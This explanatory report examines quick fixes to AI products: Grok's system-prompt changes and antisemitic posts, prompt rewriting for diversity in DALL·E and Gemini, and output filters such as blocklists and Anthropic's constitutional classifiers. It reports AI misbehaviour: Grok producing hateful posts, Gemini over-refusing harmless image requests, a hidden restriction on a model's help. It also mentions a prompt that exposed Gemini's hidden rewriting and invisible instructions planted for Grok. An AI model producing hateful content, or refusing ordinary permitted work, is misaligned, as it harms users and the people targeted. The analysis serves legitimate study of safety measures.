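The new public prompt is one possible cause. The exchange began before the earliest reported date for the "politically incorrect" instruction, but xAI may have used the instruction before publishing it. The instruction allowed politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated". In the replies that thezvi reproduces, Grok called the claims about Hollywood "substantiated" and, a little later, wrote that critics "substantiate" them. This is a small hint that Grok had the instruction, but the similar wording could easily be a coincidence.

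Training is another possible cause. Before xAI gave its explanation, thezvi doubted that the "politically incorrect" line alone could have done this and suspected fine-tuning. Musk had, after all, been asking for training material. Musk also blamed the model. In a 12 July post reproduced by Maginative (2025), he wrote that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both "woke" answers and MechaHitler. He said he had spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the trained model beneath the product's instructions.

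Musk's remark seems to contradict xAI's claim that the fault was independent of the model, but both can be partly true. The old instructions may have triggered behaviour the model learned in training. xAI's ablations could show that Grok stopped producing such replies without the three lines, but not that a differently trained model would have produced them when given those lines. Thezvi was confident that adding the "politically incorrect" line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have had this result, but reported no test of this.

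To settle the matter, someone would have to run the June and July versions of the model on the same threads, each with and without the changed instructions. xAI may have the weights, code and threads for this, but outsiders do not. They also cannot rely on screenshots, because a post may contain invisible instructions to Grok. Asking Grok would not help, because it cannot reliably report its own settings. The record supports the view that instructions contributed to the posts of 8 July, though xAI has not published its ablation results. It does not show how much training contributed, or what caused the exchange about Hollywood.

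### Grok 4 and the name that came back

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July. It soon had two new faults, both connected with its ability to search the web and X.

Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web. It found jokes about the previous day's scandal and answered "MechaHitler". Removing the instructions behind the posts of 8 July was not enough to keep the name out of Grok's answers, because a later model could still find it online.

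The other fault appeared when users asked for Grok 4's opinion. In one test, Willison asked it to say in one word which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) notes that the system prompt told the model to find sources representing all sides of a controversy, not to look up Musk's posts. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and, because xAI had made it, looked for what the company or Musk might have said. When users asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok 4 compared a range of sources.

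By 13 July, xAI had added a note to the prompt saying that this was not the policy it wanted and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". On 15 July it announced further changes to the prompt, which Willison (2025) reproduces. xAI instructed Grok to answer from its own analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. For questions about its identity, behaviour or preferences, xAI told Grok to distrust outside sources and avoid searching. xAI later added the words "even when asked" to this instruction, presumably because the first wording left a gap.

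These lines are quick fixes in the strict sense, and they address whole classes of question, not just the one about a surname. But the ban on searching probably has a drawback, because a user who asks how xAI changed Grok's behaviour last week needs a recent source, and the model's weights don't contain one. The fix also makes Grok rely more on its trained knowledge, which Musk had just called garbage. Thezvi also thought that xAI needed carefully chosen training data, not another shortcut.

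The corrections stayed in the prompt for some time. *Don't Change My View*, a September 2025 study of political bias in language models, reprints a Grok 4 prompt that still has the instruction about identity. The prompt also has an instruction to reject any "inappropriate or vulgar" posts of its own that Grok finds on X or the web.

### Which changes were fixes

The table classifies the main changes by their apparent purpose.

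| Date in 2025 | Change | Kind of change | New problem that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump | Probably a fix | Grok disregarded relevant evidence |
| 14 May | Instruction about South Africa | Unauthorised, purpose unknown | "White genocide" in unrelated replies |
| 6–7 July | Allow politically incorrect claims | Change of direction | Political shift; role in the antisemitic posts unresolved |
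| 7 July, 11 pm | Deprecated instructions return | Accident | Antisemitic posts |
| 8 July | Disable @grok and remove instructions | Fix | No text replies for a time |
| 11 July | Distrust secondary sources such as mainstream media | Partly a fix, partly a change of direction | Further shift to the right |
| 13–15 July | New lines for Grok 4 | Fix | None reported |
| 15 July | Allow politically incorrect claims again | Change of direction | None reported |

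The change of 11 July is hard to classify because xAI made it alongside the apology. According to The Decoder, xAI used the new prompt to tell Grok to assume bias on X as well as in the media, which could make Grok less likely to echo hostile posts. But xAI also told it to avoid simply repeating consensus views, which had little to do with the failure.

Only three of the eight changes look like fixes, and a fourth was partly one. Of the three, only the line added in February is known to have made Grok's answers worse. The two most notorious failures, in May and on 8 July, followed an unauthorised change and an apparent accident, respectively. The Grok case is therefore strong evidence that a few lines of instructions can cause serious harm in a live product, but weaker evidence that fixes cause new errors.

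The count would be higher if it included everything that Musk called a fix. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". WUSF (2025) reported that Musk said he would "fix that by morning", after which the answer became "low fertility rates". The first answer was an opinion on a contested question, not a malfunction, so Musk was changing the chatbot's position, as he had promised to do with its answer about political violence.

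Even so, frequent changes of any kind make an accident like the one on 7 July more likely, because each time a developer replaces an instruction, the old version may remain somewhere in the code.

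## Rewriting the user's request in image generators

xAI changed the instructions that Grok received from its developer. Developers of image generators also change the words that come from the user, and their most disputed reason for doing so is to correct bias in pictures of people.

OpenAI's DALL·E 2 had this bias from its first preview in April 2022. Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist* reported that in OpenAI's documentation, the prompt "CEO" produced only white-looking men in business suits, while "nurse" and "personal assistant" produced women. Stanford HAI's *Demographic Stereotypes* (2023), a brief on research at the university, describes a wide range of biases about different communities in the major image generators.

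OpenAI had filtered explicit images out of the training data, which risked making the imbalance worse. In *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, it reported that models trained on the filtered data sometimes drew more men and fewer women. OpenAI later explained that women appeared disproportionately often in the sexual images the filters removed. The company adjusted its training to counter this effect, but the prompt "CEO" still produced images of white men.

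### What OpenAI changed in July 2022

On 18 July 2022, OpenAI announced a fix in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, a new technique applied "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. If that compares two percentages, the figure before the change was at most about 8%, because 12 times anything higher would exceed 100%. OpenAI didn't publish either percentage or explain how the technique worked.

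Users soon found a way to test for hidden changes to their prompts. Andy Baio, a Twitter user, gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes the resulting images of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding these words to the ends of some prompts. If the software adds "black" to Baio's prompt, the model receives "a sign that spells black" and draws a sign with that word.

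Richard Zhang of Adobe Research got similar results, according to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022). When he asked for pixel art of a person holding a text sign "that says", the image showed a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE". Jamie Simon, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine that coherent text rarely appears in generated pictures unless it is in the prompt, so the word is unlikely to have appeared by chance.

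OpenAI then confirmed part of what users had inferred. A spokesperson told New Scientist that the company modified "underspecified" prompts. When a prompt described a generic person, the system would tell DALL·E 2 to add a race and gender, "with weights based on the world's population". The spokesperson did not say exactly which words were added, where they went in the prompt, or how the software recognised an underspecified request. The sign tests are good evidence on the first two points, but the method of recognition remained unknown.

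The change corrected the reported failure. The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases* reported that "CEO" had produced almost exclusively white men before the update and a much more diverse set of people afterwards. The change also caused a small regression, since someone who wanted a picture of a blank sign could now get one reading "BLACK".

### How rewriting works and where it breaks

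A rewriting rule for pictures of people has four steps:

1. Detect whether the request calls for people.
2. Decide whether the request already settles who they are.
3. If it doesn't, add a description.
4. Generate the picture from the new prompt.

Suppose a user asks for "a portrait of a firefighter". The request mentions a person but no race or gender, so the software adds a description chosen at random, perhaps "a South Asian woman", and the image model draws her. If the user had asked for "a white firefighter", the software should have left the request unchanged.

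OpenAI documented several errors from this rewriting in DALL·E 3, where ChatGPT rewrote the prompts. A prompt about tiny potato kings didn't call for any people, but the rewritten version added a middle-aged Filipino man and a freckled young white woman among the potato citizens. Even one added word can change the rest of a picture in ways a developer can't easily predict. Adding "Japanese" to the description of an elderly man in a park changed the blurred scenery behind him as well as the man. In another test, the prompt gave a guitarist's ethnicity but not a violinist's. Describing the guitarist as "Asian" made the violinist look Asian too, while describing him as "African" had no such effect.

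The rule can also fail to apply. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) tested DALL·E 3 in March and April 2024 and read the rewritten prompts. For "a group of rich people", ChatGPT added the word "diverse", and slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed some variety of skin tones. For "rich people" alone, it added nothing about diversity. For "a successful person", none of the 20 rewritten prompts mentioned ethnicity, gender or age, and all 20 pictures showed someone who appeared to be a young white man. The samples are small, but this last result is clear. "A successful person" is also similar to "CEO", the request that had embarrassed OpenAI two years earlier.

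OpenAI knew at launch that the second round of rewriting it left out would have worked better. In its tests of how closely each version matched the intended behaviour, the unadjusted instructions scored 60.8, the adjusted instructions it released scored 64.0, and the best version with a second round scored 77.1. OpenAI warned that the scores are meaningful only relative to one another. The released version improved on the unadjusted instructions by about a fifth as much as the best version did.

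The hardest step is deciding whether the request already settles who should appear. "German soldiers in 1943" contains no word for ethnicity, yet the nationality and date settle it almost completely. Software that looks only for words like "white" or "Asian" will find none and add a description that contradicts the request. Location matters too. Baum and Villasenor point out that street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo should reflect the people who live there. Weights based on the world's population may suit a request for a firefighter that gives no location, but they would misrepresent the people on a street in Tokyo.

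### Gemini's pictures of people in 2024

Google's Gemini app made this failure famous. In early February 2024, Google added image generation to Gemini, using the Imagen 2 model. Within three weeks, users were sharing its pictures of Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era. Gemini also often failed to fulfill requests for images of white people, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*.

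On Wednesday 21 February, Google said that Gemini was "missing the mark". The next day, it paused Gemini's generation of all images of people (Fortune, 2024). Associated Press reporters then found that Gemini wouldn't draw even a big crowd (Cheddar, *Google suspends Gemini AI chatbot from generating images of people*).

Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, described two faults in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" over time, and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

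The two faults need separate explanations. Adding ethnicities to a prompt could easily produce a Black Founding Father, but it wouldn't by itself make Gemini refuse a request. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* attributed the refusals to prompt rewriting. Raghavan attributed them to excessive caution, which fits better with the over-refusal that safety training can cause in other models.

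Raghavan wrote about "tuning" and never mentioned rewriting. Google's word could refer to either fine-tuning the model or changing how prompts were rewritten. Michigan Public took it to mean fine-tuning, which would change the model's weights, but OpenAI's DALL·E 3 report had used "tuned" for adjusting the instructions ChatGPT followed when rewriting prompts.

The most direct evidence of rewriting came from Peter Gostev, an AI specialist. About two weeks before the pause, he published a prompt that got around Gemini's restrictions and made it display the text it submitted when generating images. McKay's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* reports that Gostev saw explicit mentions of different ethnicities added to users' requests. A chatbot can invent such text, but this text matched the pictures users were receiving.

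Journalists differed in how firmly they reported that Gemini rewrote requests. Platformer stated it as fact but quoted no confirmation from Google. It also advertised a podcast interview with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as covering why Gemini rewrites prompts, but this was the journalists' description, not a quotation from Hassabis. The Decoder wrote only that Google "appears to use a similar mechanism" to OpenAI's.

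Google declined to answer the Washington Post's questions, according to the Anchorage Daily News reprint of the Post's story, *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024). Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, suggested two possible mechanisms. Google might have been adding ethnic terms to prompts, so that "portrait of a chef" became "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". It might also have been favoring images with darker skin tones when choosing what to display. The second mechanism seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the image model would first have had to draw a dark-skinned German soldier from 1943 without being prompted to.

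Google does rewrite requests in its later products. According to Google Cloud's developer documentation, *Use prompt rewriter*, a language model rewrites prompts by default for several versions of Imagen 3 and Imagen 4. Google says this adds detail to improve quality, so it isn't evidence that ethnicities were added to prompts for Imagen 2. Programmers see the rewritten prompt only if their own was shorter than 30 words.

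Gemini very probably rewrote requests to add ethnicities, though Google did not confirm this in its public explanation. The exact instructions remain unknown, as does whether the system checked for historical context and whether ranking or training contributed.

Gemini also differs from DALL·E 2 in timing. Google tuned the feature before launch to avoid failures it had seen in earlier image generators, so the tuning wasn't a quick fix to a live product, though the pause was. The tuning may still have been hasty. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work, and that Google's staff probably hadn't been given the resources to do it properly in the time available.

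Google at first expected the pause to be short. On 27 February its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff a relaunch in the coming weeks, with better evaluations and more adversarial testing. Hassabis hoped the feature would return within "the next couple of weeks, few weeks", according to PhoneArena's *Google's Gemini AI image tool will be up in no time*. Google did not begin to restore images of people until late August 2024, and then only to paying subscribers, in English. By then it had replaced Imagen 2 with Imagen 3, so outsiders can't tell how much of any improvement came from changes to how Google rewrote users' requests.

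### Measuring the loss of historical accuracy

Screenshots show that an error can happen, but they are a poor guide to how often, because people share the most absurd ones. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured the effect on a fixed set of historical requests.

Of the 756 test cases, 600 were about race and 156 were about gender. Each case paired a historical event with a group of participants and recorded which races or genders took part and which were in the majority. GPT-4o derived these records from Wikipedia passages. Two people checked 130 of the records and judged about 93% correct.

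The researchers asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2, an image model with public weights, to draw the faces of each group. They repeated the requests with one of two additions. The first asked for people "from diverse racial groups" or from diverse gender groups. The second added the condition that anyone could hold the role, whatever their skin colour, race or gender. A classifier then assigned each face to one of seven racial groups or one of two genders.

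For race, one of their measures of accuracy for a single picture is

(groups correctly shown + groups correctly left out) / 7.

If all the participants in an event were white and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian faces, the picture is right about five of the seven groups, one that it shows and four that it leaves out, so it scores 71%. Because most groups are absent from most pictures, even a badly wrong picture can get a respectable score.

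The table gives DALL·E 3's average score on this measure. The last three rows combine each addition with a possible remedy.

| Prompt | "Diverse racial groups" wording | "Anyone can hold the role" wording |
|---|---|---|
| No addition | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| Addition alone | 56.6% | 56.4% |
| With "Think step by step" | 64.8% | 62.9% |
| With facts from a language model's memory | 66.1% | 60.9% |
| With facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 69.5% |

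Either addition lowered accuracy by a little over eight percentage points. Stable Diffusion 2's accuracy fell three to five points from 63.7%. Without the additions, DALL·E 3 drew about 1.3 more racial groups per picture than was historically accurate, and the additions raised this excess to between 2.0 and 2.2. Errors by the face classifier could account for part of the excess, as could OpenAI's own rewriting of prompts, because the researchers used DALL·E 3 with its default settings.

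Averaged over the two wordings, the additions made DALL·E 3's pictures more racially diverse in 54.7% of cases. Accuracy fell in 63.8% of those, or about 35% of all the race cases. The gender results also show a loss of accuracy, but they are less reliable because one row is identical to two decimal places for both models, which looks like a copying error.

These results are strong evidence that an indiscriminate request for diversity makes historical pictures less accurate. They don't measure how often a real product makes the error, because Wan and colleagues added the request for diversity to every prompt, and every prompt was historical. A product that recognised historical prompts would do better. The models are also old. DALL·E 3 dates from 2023, and Stable Diffusion 2 is older.

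The researchers propose establishing the facts before rewriting the prompt. A language model first lists who took part in the event, either from memory or from Wikipedia passages, and then adds this information to the image prompt. With Wikipedia, accuracy was higher than when nothing was added to the prompt. Telling the language model to think step by step worked less well. Even when it correctly identified that only men were present, the request for diversity could lead it to plan how to change that fact.

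The Wikipedia result probably overstates how well the remedy works, because the researchers had used the same search method on Wikipedia to derive the correct answers. When the language model relied on its training instead, accuracy ended above its original level with one wording and four points below it with the other. The test didn't include ordinary requests, such as "a group of doctors", so it didn't measure whether the remedy would preserve the correction where it is wanted. The remedy didn't work with Stable Diffusion 2, because the longer prompts produced meaningless pictures.

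### What a context check costs

In a hypothetical example, a product receives 1,000 requests for pictures of people, and in 50 of them the historical setting determines who should appear. A rule rewrites 60% of requests, regardless of context. It makes 30 of the historical pictures inaccurate while adding variety to 570 of the other 950.

The developer adds a check that recognises 90% of the historical requests and leaves them unchanged, so only three of the 30 spoiled pictures remain. But the check also mistakes some ordinary requests for historical ones, perhaps because they mention a castle or a uniform. If it does this with 10% of them, the rule skips 57 requests that it would have corrected.

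| | No context check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Historical pictures spoiled | 30 | 3 |
| Ordinary requests given more variety | 570 | 513 |

The check prevents 27 errors but misses 57 corrections. Ordinary requests are 19 times as common as historical ones, so even a small error rate among them leads to many missed corrections. Errors prevented and corrections missed would be equal if the check wrongly skipped 27 of the 570 ordinary requests, or about 4.7%.

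The developer might still prefer the check at 10%, because the two kinds of error aren't equally bad. A picture of a Black soldier in Nazi uniform is plainly false and may be offensive. One more picture of a white chief executive is plausible on its own, and the harm comes from seeing hundreds of them with hardly anyone else. Developers will also notice a false historical picture sooner, because one screenshot is enough to show the error, while finding a skewed default requires generating many pictures and counting.

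According to McKay, Adobe's image generator instead uses the location in a user's profile to show ethnicities common in that region, unless the user asks for a specific one. This could help with an ordinary request for a firefighter, but it wouldn't by itself produce an accurate picture of the signing of the American constitution for a user in Kenya, so the generator also needs to check the context of the request.

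### Whether the correction was worth making

Critics of the DALL·E 2 change objected that it left the model as biased as before. Offert and Phan wrote that OpenAI's technique "did not fix the model but the user", because it changed what people had asked for. In New Scientist, Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the change a sticking plaster and said the real problem was the culture that produced the training data.

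Casey Fiesler, who studies AI ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, agreed that rewriting requests was a band-aid but told The Daily Beast that it was "better than nothing". Users see the pictures, not the model's weights, so there is a case for judging the product by its pictures. That argument is good where the rewriting rule works, but where the rule doesn't take effect, users get the model's original bias, as they did when they asked DALL·E 3 for "a successful person".

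There is also a reasonable case for some variety by default. Platformer noted that Google doesn't know who is using Gemini or whom they expect to see, so showing a range of people makes it more likely that one picture will suit the user. This doesn't justify changing the race of historical figures or refusing to draw white people on request. Conservative commentators accused Google of anti-white bias. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse any group, while Pichai conceded to staff that some responses had "shown bias" and called this "completely unacceptable".

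Researchers measured both the bias and the inaccuracy. Making the rule act more often reduces bias but increases inaccuracy, and only a better judgement of context can reduce both. Sourojit Ghosh, a researcher quoted by the Associated Press, thought Google could probably find a way to take account of history, but he thought the wider harms of image generators would need more than a technical patch. One slower option is to change the training data. Adobe paid photographers to take thousands of pictures for its Firefly model, according to Platformer, which doubted that other companies would want to pay for the same.

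## Filtering outputs and blocking words

An output filter works as a quick fix because the developer can stop a bad result without knowing its cause. If a chatbot keeps generating false accusations against a real person, a rule that blocks the person's name will stop most of them the same day. It will also block every harmless answer that mentions the name.

### How the two kinds of filter decide

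A blocklist is a list of fixed strings that software searches for in text. The software usually puts the text into a standard form first, for example by making every letter lower case. If it finds a match, the user gets an error or a stock apology.

How a filter matches words affects which answers get through. If the supermarket's rule had matched only whole words, it would have allowed the recipes with unbleached flour. It would still have blocked the correct safety warning, because it doesn't check the rest of the sentence.

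A classifier gives the text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the filter blocks an answer that scores 0.83 and passes one that scores 0.78. The classifier has learned from examples, so it can recognise dangerous advice in wording that nobody has listed.

Those examples take time to produce. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filter should allow and forbid. One version allows explanations of the properties of household chemicals and forbids help with acquiring restricted ones. A language model then generates requests and answers of both kinds, and the company trains the classifier on them. To change what the filter blocks, staff can edit the list and retrain the classifier without retraining the deployed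 model.

Developers also use blocklists and classifiers to check requests before the model answers. Some of the best-known blocklist failures involved words in the user's message.

### Checking a finished answer or a stream

Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still generating it, which is called streaming. A filter that waits for the whole answer has all the context, but the user sees nothing until the answer is finished. If the model generates 50 tokens a second, the user waits ten seconds for a 500-token answer. A filter that runs after every token can act immediately, but it has to judge incomplete text and run 500 times for the same answer.

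*SentGuard* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the filter checks the text after each sentence. The product displays a sentence only after it has passed, and the model generates the next sentence during the check. A 25-sentence answer needs 25 checks.

Partial answers are hard to judge because the harm may come later. "Pour vinegar into the drain" is ordinary cleaning advice, but it becomes dangerous if the next sentence adds bleach. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) distinguishes between training a filter to detect the earliest point at which the text has become unsafe and training it to forecast whether the text will become unsafe. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) reports a monitor that scored above 95% after seeing only the first 18% of the tokens on average, about as well as filters that check the whole answer. In a 500-token answer, that would be 90 tokens, which users would already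 have seen if their screens showed each token as it was generated.

Frequent checks also create more chances for a mistake. Suppose that a harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a falsely high score, independently of the others. Over 500 tokens, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.5%.

When a classifier checks an answer token by token, one false alarm is enough to stop the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduce this risk in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by averaging scores across tokens. Their classifier computes a raw score z at each token and converts it to a probability of harm, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). During training, they replace z with its average over the latest 16 tokens. If 15 tokens score −4 and one stray token scores 8, the stray score alone would give a probability above 99.9%, but the average of −3.25 gives about 4%. The live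 system uses a similar running average that needs less memory.

When a filter blocks something, the user may see a refusal, a cut-off answer or a substitute. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page for programmers who use its models, describes all three. If the filter acts before the model has produced any text, the answer comes back empty, with a code giving the reason. If it acts midway, the stream stops, and Anthropic tells programmers to discard the part that has arrived. Programmers can also arrange for another Claude model to take over. The second model continues from the first one's partial text if the answer is streamed; otherwise, the product drops that text and the second model starts over.

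Claude's own apps notify the user of the switch, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. The conversation stays on the less capable model until the user switches back, and the original message may trigger the filter again if it is still in the conversation. The filter checks files, search results and stored memories as well as what the user typed, so a sentence on someone else's web page can trigger the switch.

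A filter can also act without the user's knowledge. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it secretly limited the model's help with developing advanced language models, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that the company then apologised and made the restriction visible, while warning that users might experience more false positives. According to the statement that Willison reproduces, a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, whereas Anthropic could target an invisible one more narrowly. But users who unknowingly receive a worse answer may believe it, while a visible refusal lets them rephrase the question or complain.

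### Why most blocks can be wrong

Three fractions describe a filter's errors:

- True-positive rate = bad answers blocked / all bad answers
- False-positive rate = good answers blocked / all good answers
- Precision = bad answers blocked / all answers blocked

The supermarket's blocklist stopped 11 of 30 dangerous answers and 9 of 200 good ones, so its true-positive rate was 37% and its false-positive rate was 4.5%. Its precision in live use also depends on how common dangerous answers are, which those tests did not measure.

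This dependence matters most when bad responses are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 million responses a day, 1 in 10,000 of them is bad, and a filter blocks 95% of the bad responses and only 0.5% of the good ones.

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad responses | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Good responses | 499,950 | 99,490,050 | 99,990,000 |

The filter makes 509,450 blocks a day, and 9,500 of them are correct. Its precision is 1.9%, so more than 98 of every 100 users it blocks had done nothing to deserve it. The general formula, for a share b of bad responses, a true-positive rate t and a false-positive rate f, is

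precision = b·t / (b·t + (1 − b)·f).

If b is 1 in 10,000, the filter would need a false-positive rate of about 0.0095% for half of its blocks to be correct. That is roughly one-fiftieth of the rate in the example.

A developer can reduce false positives by raising the threshold, but more bad answers then pass. The next table shows what might happen with the same traffic, using invented rates and rounded counts.

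| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Bad responses missed | Good responses blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% | 0.005% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 0.05% | 2,000 | 50,000 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 95% | 0.5% | 500 | 500,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.6 | 99% | 2% | 100 | 2,000,000 | 0.5% |

Each time a developer lowers the threshold to catch more bad responses, the filter blocks more good responses for each additional bad one it stops. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 stops another 1,500 bad responses and blocks another 450,000 good ones, or 300 for each bad one. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.6 blocks 3,750 good responses for each additional bad one. A developer might reasonably accept that ratio to stop instructions for a chemical weapon, but it would be absurd to accept it to stop mild swearing.

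Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false positives. They then tried combinations of thresholds for requests and outputs, and kept the one that caught the most misuse within those limits. On longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats, the false positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points. On single questions, it could be up to 5%.

False positives can also be concentrated in one subject, which an average rate doesn't show. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in false positives among questions related to chemistry, the subject of the filter, than in ordinary traffic. In the example with 100 million responses, suppose that one in 50 concerns chemistry and that all the false positives are among them. The filter then blocks a quarter of the good chemistry answers, although its overall false-positive rate is 0.5%. A chemistry teacher would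 find the product almost unusable.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

A blocklist has no threshold to adjust, so a developer can only add entries, remove them or change how the software matches them. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT had such a list when it stopped working at the name "David Mayer".

404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that ChatGPT refused to respond and ended the chat if the name "David Mayer" appeared anywhere in the prompt. The site's tests produced the same error with the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard and Jonathan Turley of George Washington University. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* reported an error with the name of Brian Hood. ChatGPT had earlier generated false statements about him. Techdirt concluded that OpenAI had responded by hard-coding certain names (writing them directly into the software).

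OpenAI explained only part of this. On Tuesday 3 December it called the inclusion of David Mayer a glitch and said one of its tools had mistakenly flagged the name, according to an Ars Technica report in the AI Incident Database. Mind Matters quotes TechCrunch's account, in which the company called the tools internal privacy tools and said ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. By then "David Mayer" worked again.

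OpenAI's explanation doesn't show why the other names were on the list. Hood's case suggests that ChatGPT's false statements about people were one reason, and commentators suspected that some people had asked for their information to be removed. But complaining about ChatGPT did not always lead to a block. When Ars Technica tried the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, ChatGPT answered normally.

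Blocking a name does well as a fix for false statements on the first of the three tests, because ChatGPT cannot repeat the accusation with the name attached. It does less well on similar requests, because the block list cannot catch an answer that identifies the person only by job and home town.

The third test is worse, because many people can share one name. Terrorist watch lists had confused one David Mayer, a theatre historian in Britain, with an ISIS member who used the name as an alias. Techdirt thought this confusion was a likely reason for the block. Internet users also suggested that the block concerned the environmentalist David Mayer de Rothschild, but Ars Technica found no evidence for this.

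Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* reports that one user changed their name to David Mayer in ChatGPT's settings, and the chatbot then refused to acknowledge it. Someone whose real name was blocked would have had similar trouble getting help with a CV or a letter. The block could also affect users with no connection to the person named. For example, a student who pasted in a reading list that included Zittrain would presumably have lost the conversation.

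### Blocked terms at Microsoft and Google

Microsoft added blocks to Copilot Designer, its image generator, in March 2024, after one of its engineers complained publicly. O'Brien (2024) reported in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* that the engineer, Shane Jones, wrote to US regulators and Microsoft's board on 6 March to say the tool made harmful images too easily. The examples CNBC published included demons alongside terms related to abortion rights, and teenagers with assault rifles.

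By Friday, Microsoft was blocking "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang reference to cannabis. Stuff (2024), a technology site, tried these prompts and received a message that something "may have triggered Microsoft's Responsible AI guidelines". Users also saw a warning that repeated attempts could lead to suspension, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Is Blocking Terms That Cause Its AI To Go Rogue*. Microsoft said it was continuously adjusting its safety filters.

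IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* noted that the tool also refused the misspelling "pro choce". Either Microsoft had listed the misspelling separately or its software blocked near matches. A list can't cover every misspelling, and blocking near matches can also block innocent words that look similar.

The fix blocked the prompts reported in the news, but the tool still produced images of violent car crashes and had copyright problems, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). The blocks also stopped legitimate requests. Neither "pro choice" nor "pro life" is offensive, and campaigners on both sides of the abortion debate use these words for themselves. The fault was in the images the model produced from them, so checking the finished picture would have addressed the problem more directly, though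 such a check would probably have taken longer to build than a list of three phrases.

Temporary blocks can also last for years. In 2015, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that the image classifier in Google Photos had labelled Black people as gorillas. Google apologised and stopped using the label. It promised to work on longer-term fixes, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces, according to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). Google later confirmed to Wired, whose report is in the AI Incident Database, that it had removed "gorilla" from searches and image tags and was also blocking "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey".

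Eight years after the original error, The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) found that Google Photos still couldn't find gorillas. Image recognition had improved greatly by then, but the newspaper reported that the companies still feared repeating the mistake. Their caution is understandable, because another racist label would be a scandal, while a failed search for gorilla photos is a mild annoyance. But a block can then outlast the fault it was meant to cover, especially when few people complain about what it hides.

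### The cost of modern classifiers

The best public measurements of classifiers' drawbacks come from Anthropic, which uses classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These classifiers took much longer to develop than a quick fix would, so they show roughly what careful work can achieve.

An early prototype by Sharma and colleagues refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, because they had designed it to resist misuse above almost all else. They then greatly expanded the list of permitted topics, reset the thresholds and increased the variety of training examples. The improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

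A narrower version of the classifiers, covering only chemical weapons, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations. That is about 19 more refusals, so the true increase could easily be from 0.2 to 0.55 points. The classifiers also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Cunningham and colleagues reduced this computation with a two-stage system. The first stage is a linear probe, which multiplies values the model has already computed by learned weights and adds up the results. In their example with two of Google's Gemma models, a probe on the larger model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while using the smaller model as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion. If the probe's score is high, a larger classifier reads the request and answer together. The system then combines both scores, giving slightly more weight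 to the probe's.

The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. It can raise many false alarms because they use some computation but don't lead directly to a refusal. The base rate of bad responses is also higher in the second stage. If 5.5 million of 100 million responses reach it, including nearly all of the 10,000 bad ones, bad responses are about 18 times as common there as in overall traffic.

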